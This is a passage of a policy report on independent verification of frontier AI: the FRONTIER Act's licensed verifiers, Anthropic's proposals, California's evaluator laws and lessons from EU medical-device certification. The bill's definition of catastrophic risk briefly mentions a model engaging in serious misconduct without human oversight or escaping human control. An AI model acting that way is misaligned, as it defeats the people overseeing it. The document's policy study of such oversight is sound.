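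Hadfield and Clark, who updated the argument in 2023, wrote that for the market to work, it needs enough regulators to give companies a choice, and enough companies that no regulator depends on one client. Government must be able to measure results and be willing to punish regulators that miss the target. Otherwise companies will pick the most lenient regulator, and the strict ones will go out of business.

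Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Only a handful of companies would have to hire a verifier, and a verifier's success can't be measured by counting catastrophes that haven't happened. A verifier of AI might use a useless test for years without anyone finding out, whereas the regulator of self-driving cars would learn fairly soon whether its methods worked.

Fathom, the nonprofit whose essay described the lack of oversight of evaluators, has promoted the idea to lawmakers across the United States. It says it "developed and championed" independent verification for AI. Philanthropists fund it and it takes no corporate donations, so it has no obvious financial stake in who gets a licence. But its reputation is tied to the idea, so it is not a neutral judge of bills that adopt it.

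Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for lesser harms, but concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. The main federal bill, however, relies on competition in the compulsory part.

### Who would have to do what

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. According to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026), they drew it from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft they had released in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the lower ones.

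**Developers under the FRONTIER Act**

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; get a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
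| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

The revenue and spending tests include affiliates, so an AI laboratory can't stay in a lower tier by being a small part of a large group. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

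The yearly auditor would check whether a developer had followed its own framework, while the IVO would have to judge whether the framework was adequate.

Only the IVO needs a licence. The yearly auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the findings. But no official approves the auditor beforehand, and the bill provides no way to disqualify a bad one. A company in the middle tier could meet all its obligations without dealing with a licensed evaluator.

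The developer may also require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid it to copy or keep documents, or even to take notes. The developer must keep the auditor's full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. But the bill doesn't require anyone to keep the evidence behind the report, so an inspector who later doubted an audit might have little to examine. The rules for IVOs are better on this point because both the IVO and the developer must keep the supporting material for at least five years.

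### What an IVO would do

An IVO would get access, on request, to the unredacted documents, staff and systems it reasonably needed. A developer could impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe in its report any important limits on its access. Its work would cover models the developer used only internally, which outsiders now rarely see.

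Under the bill, a licensed organisation would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the developer and the government at the same time. By contrast, the outside team at OpenAI had to negotiate its text with the company before anyone else read it. A developer could still redact the public version, but officials would already have the original. They could also review a redaction that they or a state attorney general thought too broad.

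If the report recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO what it had done or planned to do. The IVO would then have seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the government a summary that included this opinion.

Models change between reports, and the bill deals with this better than a yearly certificate does. An IVO would have seven days to file a supplementary report after learning something that invalidated an earlier finding. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance to reproduce a result or after a serious incident.

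An IVO could subcontract parts of an assessment to specialists but would remain responsible for the whole. A small, specialised evaluator could therefore take part without its own licence, but it would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

The procedure is weakest after the IVO finds a fault. A developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, and the government can have someone check whether it has acted on them, but no provision plainly requires the developer to carry them out. A developer could reply on time that it planned to do nothing and still comply with the reporting rules. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, wants government to have more tools for making companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

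### The standard IVOs would apply

Regulatory markets depend on a clear target. The bill's target is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious misconduct without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

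The test can be very permissive if read literally. A model with benefits worth $10 billion and a one in ten chance of contributing to a $2 billion disaster has an expected loss of $200 million, so it would pass easily, although few people would call that risk acceptable. A verifier might read the test less literally, but the definition doesn't require it to.

For larger disasters, whether the model passes depends on probabilities that no one can estimate well. If the same model might help cause a pandemic costing $10 trillion, it fails if the chance is one in 500 (an expected loss of $20 billion) and passes if the chance is one in 5,000 ($2 billion). No existing evaluation can distinguish between those two probabilities. Two honest IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and the developer would have a reason to hire the one that passed its model next time.

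Regulations could make the standard more precise. The bill orders the government to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and for IVOs' assessments, which could include particular tests or a maximum probability of disaster. But the more detailed these requirements were, the more officials would need the expertise that licensing was supposed to let them get from the market.

### Winning and losing a licence

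A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days from enactment to write the licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods and benchmarks, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get faults corrected, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular risks could advise on these decisions.

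The rules would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence on finding any of the following:

- The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change had compromised its independence from the industry.
- Models it had verified fell short of the standard.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
- It had failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

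If the models it assessed fell short, an IVO could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which the developer then failed to carry out. This would give IVOs a reason to be strict, since they could lose their licence over a lenient report. It would also encourage them to list every fault they could imagine. Developers and officials might then struggle to find the serious warnings among the defensive ones.

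The threat of losing its licence would have to be the main thing that disciplines an IVO. The bill forbids an IVO to make a material misstatement knowingly, but sets no fine for doing so. It also protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $2 billion in an AI-run cyberattack could not sue the IVO that assessed the model, however careless the assessment was.

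Some protection is arguably justified, because few evaluators could insure themselves against a billion-dollar claim. But immunity this broad removes the threat of lawsuits, which is the main pressure on a verifier from anyone other than officials. Capping damages, or keeping liability only for gross negligence, would preserve some of that pressure.

The bill gives Congress one useful check on the market for IVOs. Each year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, would report on the number of IVOs, whether they could meet demand and how independent they were of AI companies.

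### Penalties and emergency powers

A developer that refused an IVO access, failed to hire one or misled the government in its response could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. The US attorney general or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports could bring the case. A million dollars a day would hurt a small company, but a developer with billions in revenue might decide that delaying a major release by a week would cost more than the penalty.

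The emergency powers are much stronger. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use, with or without a referral. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if the danger was too imminent to allow for them.

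The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. If the danger continued, the secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it by making a fresh finding each time. Courts could review final orders, but could review provisional orders only on constitutional claims. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

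The bill would also limit the government by making these powers the only means by which federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department has already used a different power, export controls, to restrict Anthropic's Fable model. LawAI, a legal research group, described the practical effect as an order to withdraw the model from public use. The government had no written procedure and improvised a licensing system for models. LawAI took no position on whether the decision was wise, but argued that the episode showed an urgent need for legislation.

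The government could fine a developer for missing a deadline and could shut down a model that was about to cause a disaster, but it would have much less power to act against a developer whose safeguards had been inadequate for a year.

### An office created by a definition

Critics noticed soon after the bill's publication that it barely creates the office meant to run this system. The Under Secretary first appears in the list of definitions, as an official "who shall be appointed by the Secretary". No section establishes an office, authorises a budget or allows higher pay for technical experts. The fees that large developers pay would cover only the cost of registering them. The bill also doesn't require the Senate to confirm the Under Secretary, as it must for other under secretaries of commerce.

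The June draft gave the licensing work to CAISI, which already had staff and experience of testing models. *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that the draft would have established the centre in law with $100 million a year. The draft would also have let it pay technical experts above the usual government scale. The FRONTIER Act doesn't mention the centre.

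This is a serious fault, but it lies in the bill rather than in licensing, since Congress could fix it in a few paragraphs. Within six months, a new official would have to hire a team, write three sets of rules with time for public comment, and build a secure system for some of the industry's most valuable secrets. If the office were understaffed, its staff would be tempted to approve any plan that looked professional.

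Delay is another danger. The duty to hire an IVO starts only one year after the Under Secretary has licensed one with the capacity to take on work, so it would never begin if the office licensed no one. If Congress passed the same text on July 1, 2027, the rules would be due in late December. If the first licence followed in mid-2028, most developers would have until mid-2029 to hire an IVO, and the first reports might not arrive until the end of that year.

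The secretary of commerce, whom the president can dismiss at will, would choose the Under Secretary and control the emergency powers. This does little to address the worry that an administration might favour some companies or punish others. Senate confirmation and a fixed term would help a little, and giving the licensing work to a chartered board would help more.

### The bill's prospects and its effect on the states

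The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced and lists no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the AI bills approved in committee had reached the House floor. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

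It has some support in the industry. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of it in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had supported state AI laws before, but never a federal requirement for outside assessment.

The most contentious part is pre-emption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing new obligations on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws that this clause targets. The Illinois law is the one that requires audits from 2028. States could still protect children, enforce general laws and set rules for their own use of AI.

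The June draft would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and one safety group still objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act sets neither a start date nor an end date for pre-emption. Pre-emption would presumably apply from enactment, while the federal audits would begin a year later and the IVO assessments later still. A safer draft would keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement was operating.

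### Connecticut and Virginia

State legislatures have moved more cautiously. Fathom credits Virginia with the first legislation on IVOs, in April 2026, but that legislation only ordered a study, with a report due on November 1. In May, Connecticut authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs. The state sets safety outcomes, the IVOs verify whether products meet them, and participating companies get a mark of trust to show customers. California's designation scheme uses the same basic model.

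Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, so a company that expects to fail can stay out. The pilot can show whether customers value the mark, but not how an IVO behaves when a developer that needs a pass threatens to switch to another. The state could learn more by having two IVOs assess the same product without seeing each other's work. Wide disagreement would be a warning to any legislature planning to make verification compulsory.

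### Anthropic's two proposals

In June, a few days after the first federal draft appeared, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which proposed that developers of the most capable models engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months after a law is enacted. The evaluator would publish a review of the developer's own risk report, including whether it disagreed with the main conclusions and whether the redactions were justified. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except to protect confidential information.

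The framework suggested only "exploring" a licensing system, alongside published standards and public or pooled funding. It acknowledged that a mature ecosystem of evaluators did not yet exist, and said a government agency might eventually do the evaluations itself. Its computing threshold was a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. It opposed pre-empting state laws unless Congress enacted rules at least as strong as the framework's strongest proposals.

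A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress was weaker. Politico published it on October 16, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised its main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers. Developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

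Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence. Hashim (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that they could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. This is the failure Hadfield and Clark warned about, because the draft would keep the market for verifiers but remove the official who punishes bad ones.

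To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the department's view or the evaluator's. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

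Anthropic had reasons to want a court involved, since the Commerce Department had already forced one of its models off the market and a judge offers some protection against a hostile administration. Hashim also thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research. But concern about political misuse justifies letting evaluators and developers appeal to a court, not leaving evaluators without standards.

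Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the wording on pre-emption was not precise enough. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino said the draft put the June framework into legal language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that offering the draft as a starting point still showed which compromises Anthropic would accept.

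**Federal proposals for outside assessment, 2026**

| Proposal | Who decides that an evaluator is fit | Who could stop a dangerous model | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | CAISI, by licence | A court, at the request of federal or state attorneys general | Discussion draft; source of the FRONTIER Act |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Under Secretary of Commerce, by licence for IVOs; nobody for yearly auditors | Secretary of commerce, if catastrophe is imminent | Pending; lapses in January 2027 |
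| Anthropic's framework (June) | Government, through standards, ratings or possibly licences | An agency or a court; several options | Policy proposal |
| Anthropic's draft bill (October) | Evaluators certify themselves and register | A court, at the Commerce Department's request | Anthropic has promised revisions |

### Europe's experience with medical devices

The European Union has used private verifiers for medical devices since the 1990s. The manufacturer of a higher-risk device, such as an implant, must get a certificate from a "notified body" before selling it. A notified body is usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, and a certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU.

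This system failed badly in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP told its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, that it used approved medical silicone, but for years it filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. About 300,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It announced every visit in advance, never examined the company's business records and never had the implants inspected. Purchase records could have revealed that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. PIP staff hid the evidence before the inspectors came. French health officials discovered the fraud in 2010, when they inspected the factory after surgeons reported that implants were rupturing.

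The court held that the law at the time did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits, test products or check business records. They had to do more only when they had evidence that something might be wrong. TÜV Rheinland maintained, correctly, that PIP had deceived it, but French appeal courts still found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

PIP was a case of fraud, so it doesn't prove that notified bodies were generally lax. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph tested whether they were by posing as the makers of a hip implant with dangerous flaws. They found notified bodies willing to help the product towards approval. Having dozens of verifiers to choose from did not protect patients, because manufacturers were the customers and could look for a lenient one.

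The EU then tightened its supervision of notified bodies. Under a 2017 regulation, a national authority can no longer approve a notified body based only on its own assessment, and experts from the European Commission and other countries also examine each applicant. National authorities must review each notified body at least once a year. Notified bodies must make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples of their products.

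The stricter rules reduced the supply of verifiers. About 80 notified bodies existed at the time of the scandal, but only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices to 2027 or 2028. A government that starts with loose licences and tightens them after a scandal may therefore have too few verifiers left to enforce its law.

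The FRONTIER Act avoids some of Europe's mistakes. A single office would license every IVO, so a weak verifier could not look for a lenient national authority. IVOs could also examine business records and interview staff. But they would get access "upon request", and the bill does not provide for surprise visits. A developer could prepare for an assessment as PIP did, for example by giving the IVO a different version of the model from the one its staff were using. Unannounced access to usage logs would make that harder, and the licensing rules could require IVOs to ask for it.

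Under the bill, someone injured in a disaster involving an AI model could not recover damages from an IVO that had been merely negligent. French courts, by contrast, held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence to women with PIP implants.

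## Registering evaluators and removing them

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on approving AI evaluators and removing bad ones. SB 813 creates an optional designation, "independent verification organisation" (IVO), for evaluators with expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors, and from 2029 it will be illegal for unregistered auditors to sell certain audits. The state's Government Operations Agency (GovOps), which includes the department that approves the state's own technology projects, will run both schemes, neither of which is operating yet.

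Anyone who sets up a register has to decide, as California did, who must join, what applicants must prove and disclose, what the public can see, who can complain, and when to suspend or remove an evaluator.

### How the two bills changed

Both bills changed so much in August that descriptions from earlier in the year are often wrong. For example, GovBuddy's bill-tracking page *SB 813* (2026) has a summary dated September 15 that describes a new state commission, but the enacted law printed below the summary does not include one.

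Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Under the early versions, collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, its developer would have had a defence in court. Amendments changed this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. By January 2026, the bill no longer contained that presumption. Under the enacted law, an audit done to an identified standard is relevant evidence in such a case, but not conclusive.

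The commission lasted longer, until an amendment on August 24. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) described it as a seven-member body that would write a minimum standard for AI systems and a stricter one for developers that wanted to exceed the minimum. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the commission's removal in a letter of August 25. The bill also no longer requires the state to write safety standards. GovOps must convene working groups to help identify standards, but no provision requires it to adopt any.

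In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presented the law as the first of its kind in the country, although Connecticut had authorised its pilot with IVOs in May.

AB 1405 changed less. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Assembly passed Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill by 62 votes to 4 in June 2025, but a Senate committee then held it for a year. The version that passed in August 2026 starts two years later than Bauer-Kahan planned and gives GovOps a limited power to investigate auditors.

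**California's two laws on evaluators**

| | SB 813 (designation) | AB 1405 (registry) |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | Evaluators with expertise in assessing AI risk | Anyone auditing the controls a company needs to comply with state law |
| Compulsory? | No | Yes, from January 1, 2029 |
| Deadline for GovOps | Rules by January 1, 2028; no date for the first designation | Registry by January 1, 2029 |
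| Check on entry | GovOps considers expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence | Applicant discloses information; no test of competence |
| Fees | None mentioned | Yearly, up to the reasonable cost of running the registry |
| Record-keeping | Five years for anything redacted from the yearly report | Ten years for audit reports and the evidence behind them |
| Removal | GovOps must write procedures to suspend or terminate | Written notice, then a chance to correct the fault or contest the removal |
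| Estimated cost to the state | Unknown | $5 million to $10 million a year, estimated for an earlier version |

### People or firms

A register can list people, firms or both. Listing people suits a young field, because good testers keep their standing when they change jobs and clients can see who will do the work. But the employer signs the contracts, keeps the records and usually has the financial ties to developers. If the overseer removes one tester, a careless firm can assign another. The payment card scheme approves both people and firms.

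The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve "AI assurance", its broad term for services that measure and report how trustworthy an AI system is. The options were to certify or register individuals, put a quality mark on particular processes such as a bias audit, or have the national accreditor, UKAS, accredit whole firms. The government decided to start with individuals.

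Officials thought the market too immature for certifying processes or accrediting firms. Certifying a process can take months, makes methods harder to update and may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Accrediting firms would require general rules for companies that offer very different services. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the accountants' professional body ICAEW gives the shortage of standards as the main drawback of accreditation. The roadmap also warned against setting up a regulated professional body immediately, so Britain began with the skills and ethics that a profession would need.

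The consortium doing this work started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework among the consortium's first-year tasks. A year after the roadmap, the consortium was still working on both, according to techUK's *One year on*. Certification or registration would come later. Separately, UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

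A register of individual evaluators would help a hospital or a bank choose an adviser. It would be less useful for frontier models, because an individual's certificate wouldn't show whether their employer depended on a developer for money or access. An overseer of frontier evaluators would do better to register organisations and require each one to name a lead evaluator for each kind of work. The overseer could then check the lead evaluators' competence.

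California registers whoever sells the audit, which can be a company or a person working alone. Employees don't register separately.

### Compulsory or voluntary

Compulsory registration lets an overseer stop a bad evaluator from working. But it needs a precise definition of the work, because a vague one could require a student who publishes an experiment on a chatbot to register. A voluntary register avoids that problem, but evaluators that expect to fail can stay off it, and removal does little harm to those that join unless clients care whether an evaluator is registered.

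AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for "covered AI audits", which assess the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an earlier version that covered only audits required by statute. The enacted definition also covers audits that a company commissions voluntarily, so the registry will have some use even if California never makes audits compulsory. According to CalMatters, the state did not require independent AI audits when the bill passed.

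SB 813 is voluntary for both evaluators and developers. Evaluators can choose whether to apply, and developers can build, sell or run an AI system in California without hiring an IVO or undergoing an audit. A developer that dislikes the designated IVOs can hire another evaluator instead.

### Proving competence

Tamarack, an imaginary nonprofit with 12 staff, tests whether AI models could help a novice make a chemical weapon. It has also begun to audit whether developers follow their safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish these frameworks and comply with them. Tamarack wants to become an IVO for its chemistry tests, and it will have to join the registry to continue its framework audits after 2028.

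Tamarack's IVO application must describe its qualifications, how it meets GovOps's criteria, and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. It must also include any documents GovOps needs to verify these claims. GovOps will consider whether Tamarack can assess the risks of an AI system, whether its staff have enough technical expertise, how it manages conflicts of interest, and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

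The law sets no minimum for any of these. The Business Software Alliance complained that an applicant would not have to show any experience of AI assessments, any accreditation or any independent check on its methods. The criticism is fair, but GovOps can fix the problem because it may consider more than the four criteria. It could set Tamarack a practical exercise like those in FedRAMP's cyber range, or ask for two past evaluations with full transcripts.

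The criteria refer to assessing an AI system or model "in operation", which might not include a model still in training. Pre-release testing matters most for dangerous capabilities, so GovOps should make clear that the criteria cover it.

Registration requires much less. Tamarack must provide its name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards Tamarack applies and explain any claims it makes about its accuracy, but Tamarack may redact trade secrets. AB 1405 doesn't require GovOps to judge the procedure and gives no grounds for refusing an applicant, so a complete form and a fee will probably be enough to register.

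Once registered, Tamarack must staff each audit with people who collectively have the skills for it, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. But GovOps may not find out whether it does so until someone complains.

The fee could be a bigger obstacle for a small nonprofit than the form. GovOps estimated that the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations. If fees covered the full cost, 50 registered auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 500 would each pay $10,000 to $20,000. For comparison, the UK government counted 524 companies in the country's whole AI assurance market, few of which would audit a frontier developer.

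GovOps can charge less than the full cost, but the rest would have to come from the state budget. The estimate dates from August 2025, before the bill included investigations, so the final version may cost more. The cost of SB 813 is even less certain. According to CalMatters, Assembly staff expected the version with the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars, but said the cost of its final version was unknown.

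### One grade or several

A single grade is easy to understand and cheap to run, but a client could not tell from it what kinds of work Tamarack was competent to do. The tiers and speciality endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose would solve this. They would also let a newcomer start with limited work and move up, which is harder under a scheme that requires years of experience at the outset.

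Brundage and colleagues also grade audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". At AAL-1, the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and a broader look at the company's risks. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. They consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and AAL-2 a near-term goal for leading developers. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

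An overseer could combine the two scales by approving an evaluator for a particular risk up to a particular level. Tamarack might qualify for chemical evaluations at AAL-1 but need better security before it could handle the confidential material required for AAL-2. Clients could then see how much confidence an evaluation deserved.

Grades have drawbacks in a field this small. Each speciality might have only two or three evaluators, who would be the obvious people to examine one another but would also be competitors. The overseer would have to add specialities as new risks appeared and remove those that were no longer useful. Two or three tiers and a short list of specialities would probably be enough to begin with.

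California has two official labels for evaluators, registration and designation as an IVO. An evaluator can register without becoming an IVO, and SB 813 doesn't make registration a step towards designation.

### Declaring interests

AB 1405 bars Tamarack from auditing a developer if Tamarack has a financial, business or employment tie, other than ordinary pay for the audit, that would reasonably be expected to affect its judgement. It also can't audit a system it helped to design or run, or assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the developer on the matter under audit.

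The rule for people moving from the auditor to the developer is weaker. Tamarack's staff may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the developer during the audit, but they can accept one the day after it ends. An earlier version of the bill would have made them wait 12 months. Brundage and colleagues call for waiting periods in both directions, because an auditor who hopes to work for a client may be reluctant to annoy it.

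SB 813's independence rules also became looser in the bill's last week. According to CalMatters, the August 24 version barred an IVO from depending financially, operationally or managerially on the company it assessed. The enacted law drops financial dependence from that list. It lets an IVO accept market rates from the developer, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. GovOps must still consider whether financial relationships affect the IVO's judgement.

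Neither law requires an evaluator to publish a list of its funders and clients. The criteria for IVOs cover conflicts of interest, but registered auditors don't have to disclose their clients to GovOps. A better application form would ask evaluators to list every developer that had given them money, free computing or special access in the past two years, and any staff who had recently worked for a developer. Most of this could be published, so that readers could judge the ties for themselves and the overseer would not have to decide in advance which were too close.

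### What the public can see

From January 2029, GovOps will publish Tamarack's registration number and the information it submitted. Tamarack must display the number in any advertising for covered audits. It must also tell GovOps within 90 days about any change that makes its entry materially inaccurate or incomplete.

The registry will carry a notice that registration isn't a recommendation by the state. This is accurate, since nobody will have tested the people on the list, but clients who see an official number in an advertisement may overlook the notice. Each entry should therefore state plainly which checks GovOps has made. It should also show any past sanction and any current investigation that has passed an initial review, although the law requires neither.

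IVOs report to GovOps and the legislature once a year. If GovOps designated Tamarack in June 2028, Tamarack's first report could not be due before June 2029. The report summarises Tamarack's standards and methods. It also describes changes to its application and any changes to its governance or funding that bear on its independence. Tamarack can redact the report to protect trade secrets or security, but must give reasons and keep the full version for five years. Tamarack doesn't have to say which models it tested, what it found or whether anyone later proved it wrong, so GovOps would learn little from the report about the quality of its work.

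### Complaints without inspections

Under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor through the GovOps website. GovOps "may" then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. It must keep each report while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterwards. The auditor may not punish employees for complaining or use their contracts to silence them.

The law gives GovOps no express power to inspect an auditor that nobody has complained about. This is the law's biggest weakness, because few people will know enough to complain. The auditor's report goes to the developer, and the law doesn't require either of them to publish it or send it to GovOps. A developer that passed too easily has no reason to object, so complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff.

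GovOps can adopt regulations that are reasonably necessary to carry out the law, so it could perhaps require each auditor to submit a sample of its reports every year. But a court might find that the legislature had ruled out routine investigations by authorising investigations after complaints.

SB 813 contains no complaints procedure or inspection programme, but the omission gives GovOps more freedom. Designation is voluntary, so GovOps could make consent to inspections one of the criteria for designation, and an evaluator that objected could choose not to apply.

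Licensed accounting firms have a separate route. A firm that follows its profession's rules automatically satisfies the registry's requirements on independence and audit reports. If GovOps decides that the firm has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. The board had warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping oversight responsibilities. The final arrangement reduces the overlap, but a board experienced in financial audits might have to decide whether a firm had properly examined an AI developer.

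### Suspension and removal

Suppose that in March 2029 a former employee reports that Tamarack approved a developer's compliance with its framework without checking whether the promised tests took place. GovOps investigates and confirms the report.

Any violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. Before removing Tamarack, GovOps must explain its reasons in writing and give Tamarack a reasonable opportunity to correct the fault or contest the decision. In the meantime Tamarack can keep selling audits, because AB 1405 doesn't let GovOps suspend a registration. It also sets no fines, so GovOps has few ways to respond to a serious fault that doesn't justify removal.

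Auditors who never register face a weaker threat of enforcement. The ban on unregistered audits applies to everyone, but the powers of investigation and removal cover only registered auditors. AB 1405 sets no penalty for violating the ban, though the attorney general could probably act under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

SB 813 does provide for suspension. By 2028 GovOps must have procedures that take account of:

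- failure to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentation in applications, reports or disclosures;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- poor documentation;
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

If Tamarack were removed from the registry, it would not automatically lose its designation as an IVO. GovOps runs both schemes, so it could write a rule that removal from one triggers an immediate review under the other.

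Designations also have no expiry date. Earlier versions of the bill ended them after three years, so IVOs would have had to prove regularly that they were still competent. Under the enacted law, GovOps has to make a case against an IVO that has fallen behind, which is harder than refusing to renew its designation, especially when the problem is outdated methods rather than misconduct.

GovOps will have to decide several other questions that neither law settles, including whether it can suspend an evaluator before a full hearing. It should be able to if there is evidence of falsified results or leaked secrets, provided a hearing follows within days. For lesser faults, a public warning and a deadline would be fairer.

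Partial removal would make it easier for GovOps to act when there are so few evaluators. If Tamarack's chemistry tests were sound but its framework audits were careless, GovOps could withdraw approval for the audits alone. This is another reason to approve evaluators by speciality.

After removing Tamarack, GovOps would also have to deal with its old reports, which developers may still be citing to customers or in court. Once GovOps has identified the affected reports, it should tell the developers concerned and publish a notice if any of them had made the findings public. GovOps would also need to say when Tamarack could reapply and what it would have to show.

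### Work the laws don't cover

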